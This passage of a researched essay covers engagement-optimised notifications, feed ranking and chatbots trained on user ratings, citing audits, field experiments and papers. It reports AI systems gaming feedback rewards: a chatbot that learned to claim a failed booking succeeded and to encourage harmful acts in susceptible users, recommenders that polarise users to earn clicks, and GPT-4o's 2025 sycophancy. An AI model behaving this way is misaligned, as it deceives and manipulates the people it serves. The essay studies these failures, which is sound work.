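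As a rough illustration, suppose an appeal adds 5 messages tonight, and a user who stays will send another 5,000 over the coming months. If the appeal raises a casual user's chance of quitting by 1 percentage point, the expected loss is 50 future messages, and software that optimised for the long term would not send it. If it raises a lonely and devoted user's chance of quitting by only 0.05 percentage points, the expected loss is 2.5 messages, and the software would send it. Personalised software of this kind would learn to let casual users go and to send appeals to the people least able to leave.

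### Push systems that choose their own moments

By 2026, notification systems had begun to schedule their own checks on whether to notify a user. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes one that ByteDance runs on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, which has over a billion users. One model sets the time of the next check, minutes or hours away. At that time, a second model decides whether to send anything, and a small filter blocks unpromising attempts early to save computing power.

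The reward is 1 if the user becomes active that day, minus a penalty if they revoke permission to send notifications. Operators can adjust the penalty's weight, but the models trained only on weights between 0 and 1. The penalty for losing permission therefore never exceeds the reward for one day of activity, although the loss of permission may be permanent.

Even so, in a 14-day test the system raised active days by 0.28% and reduced the number of people revoking permission by 1.9%. The timing model also cut the share of notifications arriving within 20 minutes of the previous one by 36%. A change to the sending model reduced the share of people getting more than 30 notifications a day by 9%, though it also reduced the share getting none by 4%. ByteDance's engineers define 1 to 20 a day as moderate.

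When heavy users hadn't opened Douyin that day, the system became more likely to send them a notification as the day went on, especially in the evening, because that is when a notification is most likely to make the difference between an inactive day and an active one. For people who rarely use the app, it became less likely to send one. The system can't distinguish someone who has forgotten about Douyin from someone who has deliberately stayed off it since breakfast. If either is normally a heavy user, it is most likely to notify them just when they have nearly managed a day without the app.

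A longer trial shows that clicks can rise much more than the outcomes a business wants. Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler (2026), in *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing*, tested their company's messaging software for 11 months on 8.8 million lapsed users of a delivery app. The software chose the content, timing and channel of each message, while the control group got the app's usual messages. During the first four months, when marketing staff kept supplying new material, the number of days on which people opened the app from a notification rose by 65.3%. Days with any engagement rose by 2.8%, and days with a purchase or similar step rose by 0.3%. In the next seven months, without the staff, the rise in days with a purchase or similar step was 0.2%, with a margin of error of 0.27 points, so the effect may have been zero. Part of the gap between clicks and purchases arises because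 few visits start from a notification, so even a small number of extra visits is a large percentage rise. But a team that tracked only clicks would have greatly overestimated what its messages achieved.

Personal agents go further because they can offer to do something as well as ask for attention. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's MAI-UI team, describes an agent that reads the notifications on a person's phone and proposes tasks. When an airline cancels a flight, for example, the agent looks for alternatives, checks them against the person's calendar and asks for approval before rebooking. It also adapts to how the person responds over time. Approval is a much better signal than a click, since people can judge a specific offer. But it is less informative about whether the interruption was worthwhile, and an agent that counted approvals but not interruptions could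 get more approvals by proposing more tasks.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. That is a reasonable inference when people return on their own. Once an assistant starts conversations itself, some people return because it messaged them, and those visits show that the messages work but not that the product is useful. Counting only unprompted visits would help, though it would still include people who come back out of habit and wish they didn't.

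## Twitter's feed: what people click and what they say they want

One way to tell satisfied users from those who wish they could stop is to ask them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter (now X) users about individual posts. In 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked posts using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post, share it or spend two minutes on it. Economists call the preferences inferred from such behaviour revealed preferences, as opposed to the stated preferences people give when asked.

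### Two timelines for 806 people

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. This chronological timeline was the baseline because it depends on whom people follow but not on the algorithm's ranking.

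Participants then read both sets of tweets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions its author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said how partisan it was, whether it expressed hostility to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings varied within the chronological timeline.

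| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets the algorithm chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (+0.24 each), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (−0.17). Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. Readers did feel a little happier (+0.12), but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

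Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological timeline. Users in the audit also slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall. Engagement and stated preference conflicted on politics, where the algorithm picked tweets that users wanted less than the ones they would have seen without it.

### A timeline ranked by stated preference

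The researchers also built a third timeline from the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, −1 if they didn't and 0 if they were indifferent, and kept the top ten. This timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness.

The new timeline was less hostile because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, and so fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as before. The drawback is that people who got this feed might hear less from the other side while reading just as much abuse of it. A variant that broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favoring the less hostile one largely avoided this problem.

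This part of the study was exploratory, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of the small pool of tweets. A real platform would have thousands of posts to choose from, but it would have to predict people's survey answers with far fewer surveys than clicks to learn from. The improvement in mood is also partly a result of the study's design. People rated their feelings and their wishes in the same sitting, so if they asked for more of what cheered them up, a ranking based on those requests was bound to score well on mood. Nobody used the new timeline, so its effect on time spent or on mood after a week is unknown.

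Stated preferences also differ between light and heavy users. According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. They may use social media a lot because the algorithm suits them, or they may have come to like what it shows them.

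### Why replies mislead the algorithm

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, suggests one way that ranking by engagement goes wrong. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American X users in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label the posts for 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and compared these with the values that users said they held.

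Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted among those posts correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was very slightly positive.

People mostly liked and shared posts that fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well, and Democrats tended to reply to posts that went against their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but the weights Twitter published in 2023 counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. If every other kind of engagement counted the same as a like, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total weight. Somebody who argues with a post they hate would then get more posts like it, much as an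 angry answer to a chatbot's guilt trip counts as a longer conversation. This explanation is plausible, but Epstein and colleagues haven't tested it experimentally, and their records of personal engagement cover only 149 people.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Even a company that only wanted to please its users could make this mistake. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl because the guest clearly likes crisps, even though the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

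In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and sees items one at a time. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But each item also has a probability *p* of tempting the impulsive self, which then goes straight on to the next item whatever the reflective self wants. An item is worth *v* on average while the reflective self is interested, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. The expected number of items in a session, *T*, and the user's expected welfare, *S*, are:

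*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In both equations, the first term covers the items the reflective self wants and the second covers the extra items seen on impulse. Welfare is what the reflective self gains, so the extra items only waste time. In the table, *v* is 2 and *W* is 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items seen | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
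| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

With the original feed, the user sees five items and gains 1 from each. The tempting feed adds 0.75/0.25 = 3 items that the user doesn't want, and the user loses 1 from each. The feed that stays interesting for longer also adds three items, but the user gains 1 from each. A company that measures average session length would record the same rise from 5 to 8 in both cases and might judge the two changes equally successful.

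Collecting more session lengths wouldn't solve this in general. The equation for *T* is symmetric in *p* and *q*, so swapping their values doesn't change the distribution of session lengths among people who visit, but it can change welfare a lot.

If designers keep making the original feed more tempting, sessions lengthen and the session data look better until *p* reaches 5/6. At that point, the user sees ten items and gains nothing overall. If *p* rises further, the reflective self, which decides whether to visit, stays away, and use drops from ten items to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

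An experiment with break prompts could help tell the two feeds apart. Suppose prompts give the reflective self more chances to leave, lowering *p* from 0.75 to 0.5 in the tempting feed. Sessions there fall from 8 items to 6, and welfare rises from 2 to 4. Users of the other feed, where *p* is already zero, still view 8 items, though the prompts might annoy them slightly. In Saig and Rosenfeld's model, by contrast, breaks could increase use. Short surveys would also help by showing whether people are happier after long sessions or regret them.

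The model treats what people want on reflection as what they really want, which is debatable for someone who plans to read only serious news but then enjoys an evening of cat videos. It also leaves out habits, so in the model, using the app today doesn't affect how much people want to use it tomorrow.

### How much use people would rather avoid

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured self-control problems and habits. In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on Android phones.

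To measure habit, they offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Using the apps less also made people want them less, so they still used them 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

The researchers measured self-control problems by giving some participants an optional tool for setting daily limits that were hard to override. 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them to the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. People without self-control problems would have little reason to set such limits.

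The 22 minutes don't include the gradual effect of habit, in which overuse on one day makes overuse the next day more likely. Allcott and colleagues added this effect in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems caused 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. That estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds. The participants were also volunteers, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, so the tool was probably more effective than it would be as a button in a settings menu.

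Individuals differ widely from the average. A later brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), puts the excess at under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. A reward for minutes of use would favour whatever kept that 13% scrolling, because they can contribute the most minutes.

Cutting use improved people's wellbeing only a little. The payments raised an overall wellbeing index by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people concentrated better and felt less distracted. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression didn't change significantly. The limits raised the index by 0.04, which could be chance. Allcott and colleagues stress that people can overuse something and still get a lot out of it. Unwanted minutes are therefore a better guide to what people would change about their use than to how happy they are.

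### What happened when researchers re-ranked feeds

If feeds exploit impulses, a better ranking might improve people's mood, though they might also use the feed less. Field experiments only partly support this.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) found the clearest effect on mood in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users in summer 2024. After three ordinary days, a browser extension pushed posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down some people's feeds and inserted more of them into others'. In short surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer such posts reported feeling 5.1 points less angry and 3.7 points less sad on a 100-point scale. Seeing more of them had nearly equal effects in the opposite direction. But a survey after the experiment showed no significant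 difference in emotions, and time spent on X didn't change significantly either.

A longer experiment found smaller effects. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months, with 9,386 people. One ranking promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts, and another added reliable news. On average, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Hostility between party supporters fell slightly. Wellbeing didn't change, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the rankings that added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The team's post, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, adds that surveys within the feed found no effect either. The extension that reranked the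 feeds worked only on desktop computers, and most people scroll on their phones, so the full effect of such a ranking could be larger.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that switching the algorithm on or off did not significantly affect how people felt about their lives. They paid nearly 5,000 X users to keep to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching the other way lowered it by 0.06, which could be due to chance.

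In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The study had 742 users, according to ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025). Users spent less time on the sites and saw fewer adverts when toxic posts were hidden. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic posts attract people by making them curious. As with the bowl of crisps, people seem to consume more of something that does them no good.

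But two of the same researchers later helped measure mental health. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), filtering out toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations and raised the share of people above a cutoff for moderate symptoms by about 12 percentage points. The team suggests people may have felt lonelier and had fewer chances to feel morally better than others. The finding needs to be replicated, but it is a reason not to reward software for reducing hostility or momentary anger on the assumption that wellbeing will follow.

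### From a feed to a reminder

Designers could apply the Twitter audit's method to reminders fairly directly by asking a sample of users whether they want messages like the one they just received, as Milli and colleagues did with tweets.

That question would need changing for reminders, because people see a feed after opening the app, but a reminder reaches them when they aren't using it. The Twitter participants compared tweets with other tweets, and nobody asked them whether they wanted to be on Twitter at that moment. Someone could rate a reminder as the best of ten possible messages and still prefer not to have been interrupted. A useful survey would have to include questions about the interruption itself and cover moments when the app sent nothing.

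Prompting people to open the app also removes a protection in the two-selves model, where the reflective self decides whether to open it. With *q* at 0.8 and *p* at 0.9, a session would last 14 items and leave the user with a welfare of −4, so the reflective self would stay away. If a notification with half a sentence of gossip gets the impulsive self to open the app, the session happens anyway. Software rewarded for time in the app would get its highest reward so far from that session. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about videos embedded on other sites, where people come across content without having decided to visit the platform.

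Habit adds to the problem. In the payment experiment, each minute people cut while being paid led to roughly another half-minute cut over the following six weeks. If this also works in reverse, which the experiment didn't test, a notification that adds ten minutes of scrolling today would add about five more later. Those extra minutes would make software that plans ahead more likely to send it.

Health reminders often involve the opposite conflict. Someone who installed a walking app wants the walk on reflection but, on impulse, wants to stay on the sofa. Swiping the reminder away may be the impulsive choice, and software that treats every swipe as a considered refusal could stop sending reminders too soon. Prompts can help people act on their stated wishes even on social media. *Frictions in News Consumption* (Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman, 2025) reports a large Facebook experiment in which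 prompting people to actively choose their news sources brought the sources they followed closer to the ones they said they preferred.

A well-meant prompt can have side effects if the platform learns from how people respond. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The recommender learned from what people did during the campaign, and the platform became more engaging and stayed that way after the campaign ended. A break reminder could backfire in the same way if the app records which posts bring people back from the break and shows them more of those.

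## Ratings as the reward, from simulated users to ChatGPT

Ratings can capture irritation that clicks miss. If the reward is app use, someone who opens an app in irritation counts as a success, but they can still give the message a thumbs-down. In PEARL, for example, the thumbs ratings showed which messages people disliked. Using ratings as the reward is riskier than using them as a check, because software can raise them by telling people what they want to hear, or even by changing what they want.

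### A recommender that polarised its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call the second possibility user tampering. They imagine two students who join a media platform and click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the cover photos. The platform's records for them are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A causal model of clicks therefore needs a hidden variable for the person's interests, which the paper writes as θ.

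Recommendations can change those interests, so there are two causal paths from a recommendation to the reward:

recommendation → click → reward

recommendation → interests (θ) → later clicks → reward

Designers want the software to use the first path. The second lets it increase its reward by changing the person, and that path stays open when ratings replace clicks, because ratings also depend on people's interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if changing θ would raise the reward. They say an algorithm "exploits" tampering if it makes a recommendation that it wouldn't have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on interests.

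They tested this with a simulated recommender that shows each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender earns a reward for each click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Based on research on real social media users, they assumed that articles from the opposing side make partisan users keener on their own side. The chance of a click can't exceed 75%.

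The recommender used Q-learning, a standard method that takes later rewards into account. With partisan users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify which side they were on. In the second quarter it mostly showed them articles from the opposing side, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it showed them articles from their own side. It didn't do this to the centrist user, whom it couldn't polarise. It followed the same pattern with partisan users who weren't in its training.

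A rough calculation shows how this could increase total clicks. Suppose eight right-wing articles are enough to raise the left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones from 40% to 75%. Showing 30 left-wing articles from the start would earn 12 clicks on average. Showing the eight right-wing articles first, each with a 10% chance of a click, would earn 0.8 clicks from those and 16.5 from the remaining 22, or 17.3 in total. In a session of 14 articles or fewer, starting with the right-wing articles would earn fewer clicks than showing only left-wing ones.

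The users became polarised because the researchers wrote that effect into the simulation. The result shows that a learner can find and use such an effect, but not how strong the effect is in real people. Tampering earned similar rewards to a crude comparison policy that chose at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source. Training still led to the tampering policy each time, since nothing in the reward favoured a gentler one.

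### Penalising changes in what people want

Designers could try to predict such changes before releasing a system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate how their preferences would change under a new recommender. The model needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, because nobody can observe preferences directly.

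The method then compares the predicted preferences with what users wanted at the start and with what they would have come to want if they had seen random recommendations, which the paper uses as a rough stand-in for natural change. The new reward scores the items each user chooses under the user's current, original and natural preferences, then adds the three scores. An item that appeals to users only because the recommender has changed them gets a high score under their current preferences and low scores under the other two.

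The table gives the results for simulated users. The first recommender considers only the next choice, while the other two plan ahead.

| Preferences used to score the items | Next choice only | Planning ahead | Planning ahead, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, planning ahead produced the most engagement, but the items had no value by users' original standards. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The paper calls that loss slight, but it was larger than the gain from planning ahead. A company that cares mainly about engagement would need another reason to use the penalty.

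These scores use the simulated users' true preferences, which a real designer wouldn't have. When the team used its learned model instead, the penalised recommender still scored higher, but the model overestimated the unpenalised one's total score, at 8.9 instead of 6.3. The researchers had also set up the simulation so that shifting preferences would be rewarded.

Reminder apps have an advantage here, because random recommendations are a poor substitute for life without a recommender, whereas an app can simply withhold reminders. It can do this for a randomly chosen group for a few months, then ask that group and the users who still got reminders what they want. If enough people in each group replied, differences between their answers would show how the reminders had changed people's wishes.

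### Which version of the user should count

Even with a perfect forecast, designers would still have to decide which changes to prevent. Carroll and colleagues, whose 2024 paper includes the example of Bob and the conspiracy videos, show why "satisfy the user" is ambiguous when the user can change. They replace the usual fixed reward function with a family of functions *R*_θ, where θ covers everything that affects how someone judges an action, including beliefs and mood. The software's actions can alter θ. If no policy is best for every θ, "satisfy the user" has no single meaning.

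In one of their examples, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant could instead soothe her worries about her health until she is happy with fast food. Suppose each evening for ten days it can send a reminder to cook, a soothing message or nothing. The first soothing message permanently changes Alice. The invented scores below show how Alice judges one message before and after that change.

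| Version of Alice | Reminder to cook | Soothing message | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +2 | −6 | 0 |
| Changed | −3 | +4 | 0 |

Ten reminders to cook leave Alice unchanged and earn 20 points. Ten soothing messages earn 30, with −6 on the first evening and 4 on each of the other nine. Software that collected a rating every evening and planned ahead would therefore send the soothing messages and change her, even though the original Alice would give those ten messages a total of −60.

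Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. Applied to Alice, they give three different answers.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Choice for Alice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Alice as she is each evening | Soothe | Can make it pay to change her |
| Final reward | Alice at the end | Soothe | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Alice at the start | Cook | Can hold her to outdated goals |
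| Natural shifts | Alice as she would be without the app | Cook | Gives up on helping her grow beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | Alice each evening, if the app doesn't change her | Cook | May rule out nearly everything useful |
| Myopic reward | Alice tonight | Cook | Ignores later harm |
| Privileged reward | A version the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Needs a moral judgement |
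| ParetoUD | Every version, compared with silence | Silence | Often allows no action at all |

The last objective permits only policies that every version of the person finds at least as good as no system. No mix of the messages qualifies here, because the original Alice would accept only a mix with at least three reminders to cook for each soothing message, while the changed Alice would accept at most four reminders for every three soothing messages.

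Carroll and colleagues liken the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to the final-reward objective, because people rate a response after it has affected them. Such training can reward a chatbot for winning people over by flattery or hiding information. Relying on people's initial goals avoids some of this but can also serve them badly. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, so an assistant that held him to his original ambition would keep him miserable.

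A designer can't judge from the scores alone whether changing Alice is wrong. If her worries about food had become an obsession, a successful treatment could produce the same scores. The designer has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and can't settle that by collecting more ratings from Alice.

### Language models trained on simulated thumbs-ups

Using ratings as the reward can go wrong even without any long-term plan to change people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model with safety training. They had it respond to simulated users, trained it towards responses that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down, and repeated the process with the new version.

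In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim the booking had gone through. In another, users wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, and it learned to encourage them. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, developed them too.

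Many real users would object to such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which only some users were susceptible. Background notes described these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else suitable advice. It also did this when the notes didn't directly identify the gullible users.

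The problem would barely show in average ratings. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to harmful encouragement and give it a thumbs-up 90% of the time, but give honest advice a thumbs-up only 30% of the time. Other users give honest advice a thumbs-up 60% of the time. If everyone gets honest advice, the average approval is 59.4%. If the susceptible users get harmful encouragement instead, the average rises to 60.6%, which would look like a small improvement.

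Standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) did not reveal the harmful behaviour either. The chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved some benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk people out of booking.

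The main weakness of these experiments is the simulated users. In most settings, the researchers generated the users' ratings with the same model they were training, so the chatbot may have learned to exploit that model's quirks. Williams and colleagues also decided in advance that some users would reward harmful answers. They argue that only a small minority of users need to do so, and cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on ratings from real evaluators taught models to mislead them. Testing the most harmful cases on real users would be hard to justify ethically.

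### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Five months later, a milder form of the problem appeared in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

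OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which score things like correctness and safety. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably contributed, but the company didn't separate their effect from that of the other changes.

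Before its release, the update generally scored well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, and later said this was "the wrong call."

The user test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, as the training had. A style that earns thumbs-ups without helping people would look good in both. Return visits didn't expose the problem either. According to The Decoder's account of a New York Times investigation, the new version won its tests because people came back more often, and managers released it despite a warning from the team responsible for the model's tone. If people enjoy flattery enough to come back for it, it will raise both ratings and return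 visits.

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help when people come to regret bad advice. But someone changed by months of flattery might, like Alice, report being very satisfied.

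OpenAI's changes to its release process address the failure more directly. The company said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests are positive. Fortune (2025) reported that outside experts saw no easy fix and considered sycophancy an industry-wide problem.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists reduced sycophancy among the model's main advances, and the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new tests for emotional reliance. But many users missed GPT-4o's friendliness, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI later brought back a warmer tone. In October 2026, *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, described continuing efforts to make ChatGPT disagree with users when it should.

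### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta has published more precise measurements of what happens when a chatbot learns from its users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the hearts that users can give the Meta AI chatbot's messages. They trained a model to predict how likely a response was to get a heart, and included that prediction in the reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

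They had sensible reasons for choosing hearts. New users who gave hearts to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. The predictions were also good. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts.

The team then compared three versions with different weights on hearts, showing each to real users for at least a million prompts.

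| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often use a heart to end a conversation warmly. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye more. With the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes said goodbye to people who weren't leaving, and it did so repeatedly to one user who typed gibberish. Companion apps that urge departing users to stay have the opposite fault.

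The real number of hearts rose, as predicted, but the extra hearts didn't mean the answers were more useful. The model that predicted hearts also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals of unsafe requests, and was poor at telling true answers from false ones. In Han and colleagues' experiment, enough extra hearts could make up for a less helpful answer. They suggest that future versions reward hearts only for responses that also score highly on helpfulness.

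### Who rates, when, and who has already left

Only about one message in 1,000 got a heart, so the 28% rise means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. In training, every message without a heart counted as a zero, so someone who got the right answer and closed the app looked the same as someone who gave up in disgust.

People gave hearts mostly in certain kinds of conversation, such as bonding with the chatbot or getting help with personal writing. The largest gains from training came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People who treat the chatbot as a friend therefore strongly influence how it talks to everyone, including those who only want help with a spreadsheet.

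A rating can also come before the person knows whether the help worked. Someone who gives advice a heart at the end of a conversation hasn't yet tried the advice. Dana, the programmer with the focus assistant, would likewise rate the playlist before knowing how her day turned out.

Unhappy users also tend to leave, so software that learns from later ratings will get less feedback from them. Han and colleagues found that when the share of thumbs-down ratings on a new user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 7% lower.

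Driving critics away can raise the average rating. Suppose a walking app has 600 users who like frequent reminders and 400 who don't. With gentle reminders, everyone stays, and the two groups give average ratings of 4.4 and 3.5 out of 5, for an overall average of 4.04. With frequent reminders, the first group gives 4.6 and the second group deletes the app. The overall average rises to 4.6, so the software learns to send frequent reminders, although the app has lost two-fifths of its users.

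If the app counted each departure as a rating of 1, the frequent reminders would average 3.16 and the gentle ones would score higher. But this would also penalise the app when people like Ruth leave because they no longer need it. It would be better to contact a random sample of users, including some who have left, and ask those who left why they did. Many won't reply, and weighting the answers can correct only for differences the app has recorded.

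Ratings of ChatGPT's break reminders could easily miss the best outcome, which is that someone takes a break. OpenAI introduced the reminders in August 2025 for people in long sessions, and said it would keep adjusting when and how they appear. An example on its website has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful." Someone who takes a break might close the laptop without pressing either button, and someone who presses "This was helpful" might keep chatting. OpenAI doesn't say whether it uses these presses to adjust the reminders. If it did, it would also need to check whether people had stopped chatting.

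### How far this applies to reminder apps

Nobody has shown that a deployed reminder app changes its users' wishes to get better ratings. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender planned over a session of 30 articles, whereas most health apps use bandit algorithms, which optimize only for the next reward. These apps also choose from a short list of messages that people have written and checked, which leaves little room for an elaborate strategy.

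The experiments by Williams and colleagues are a closer match, because the chatbot learned to target susceptible users in conversations with only one response to rate. A bandit that uses information about each user could do the same if its list of reminders included a single bad message. For example, it could learn to send "You've earned a rest today" to the people who most enjoy an excuse to stay in. If a language model wrote the reminders, the bandit would have many more such messages to choose from.

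OpenAI's and Meta's experience is strong evidence of a simpler danger, that software trained on approval learns to please people at the expense of helping them. This danger is reason enough not to make ratings the main reward for a reminder app, even though the evidence doesn't show that either chatbot changed what people wanted.

Ratings can still limit which messages the software sends. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A walking app could reward extra steps but stop sending any message that gets a thumbs-down from more than, say, 5% of the people who receive it. Flattery would not raise the reward, because high ratings would not count towards it. The limit should also count people who switch off notifications soon after a message, since they can't rate the next one.

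## What happens to habits when the reminders stop

A thumbs-down can show that a reminder annoyed someone, but neither ratings nor step counts show whether that person could now manage without it. This matters most when the aim is to build a habit, which psychologists define as an action that a familiar situation triggers with little thought. If the reminder triggers the action instead, the person may stop doing it once the reminders end.

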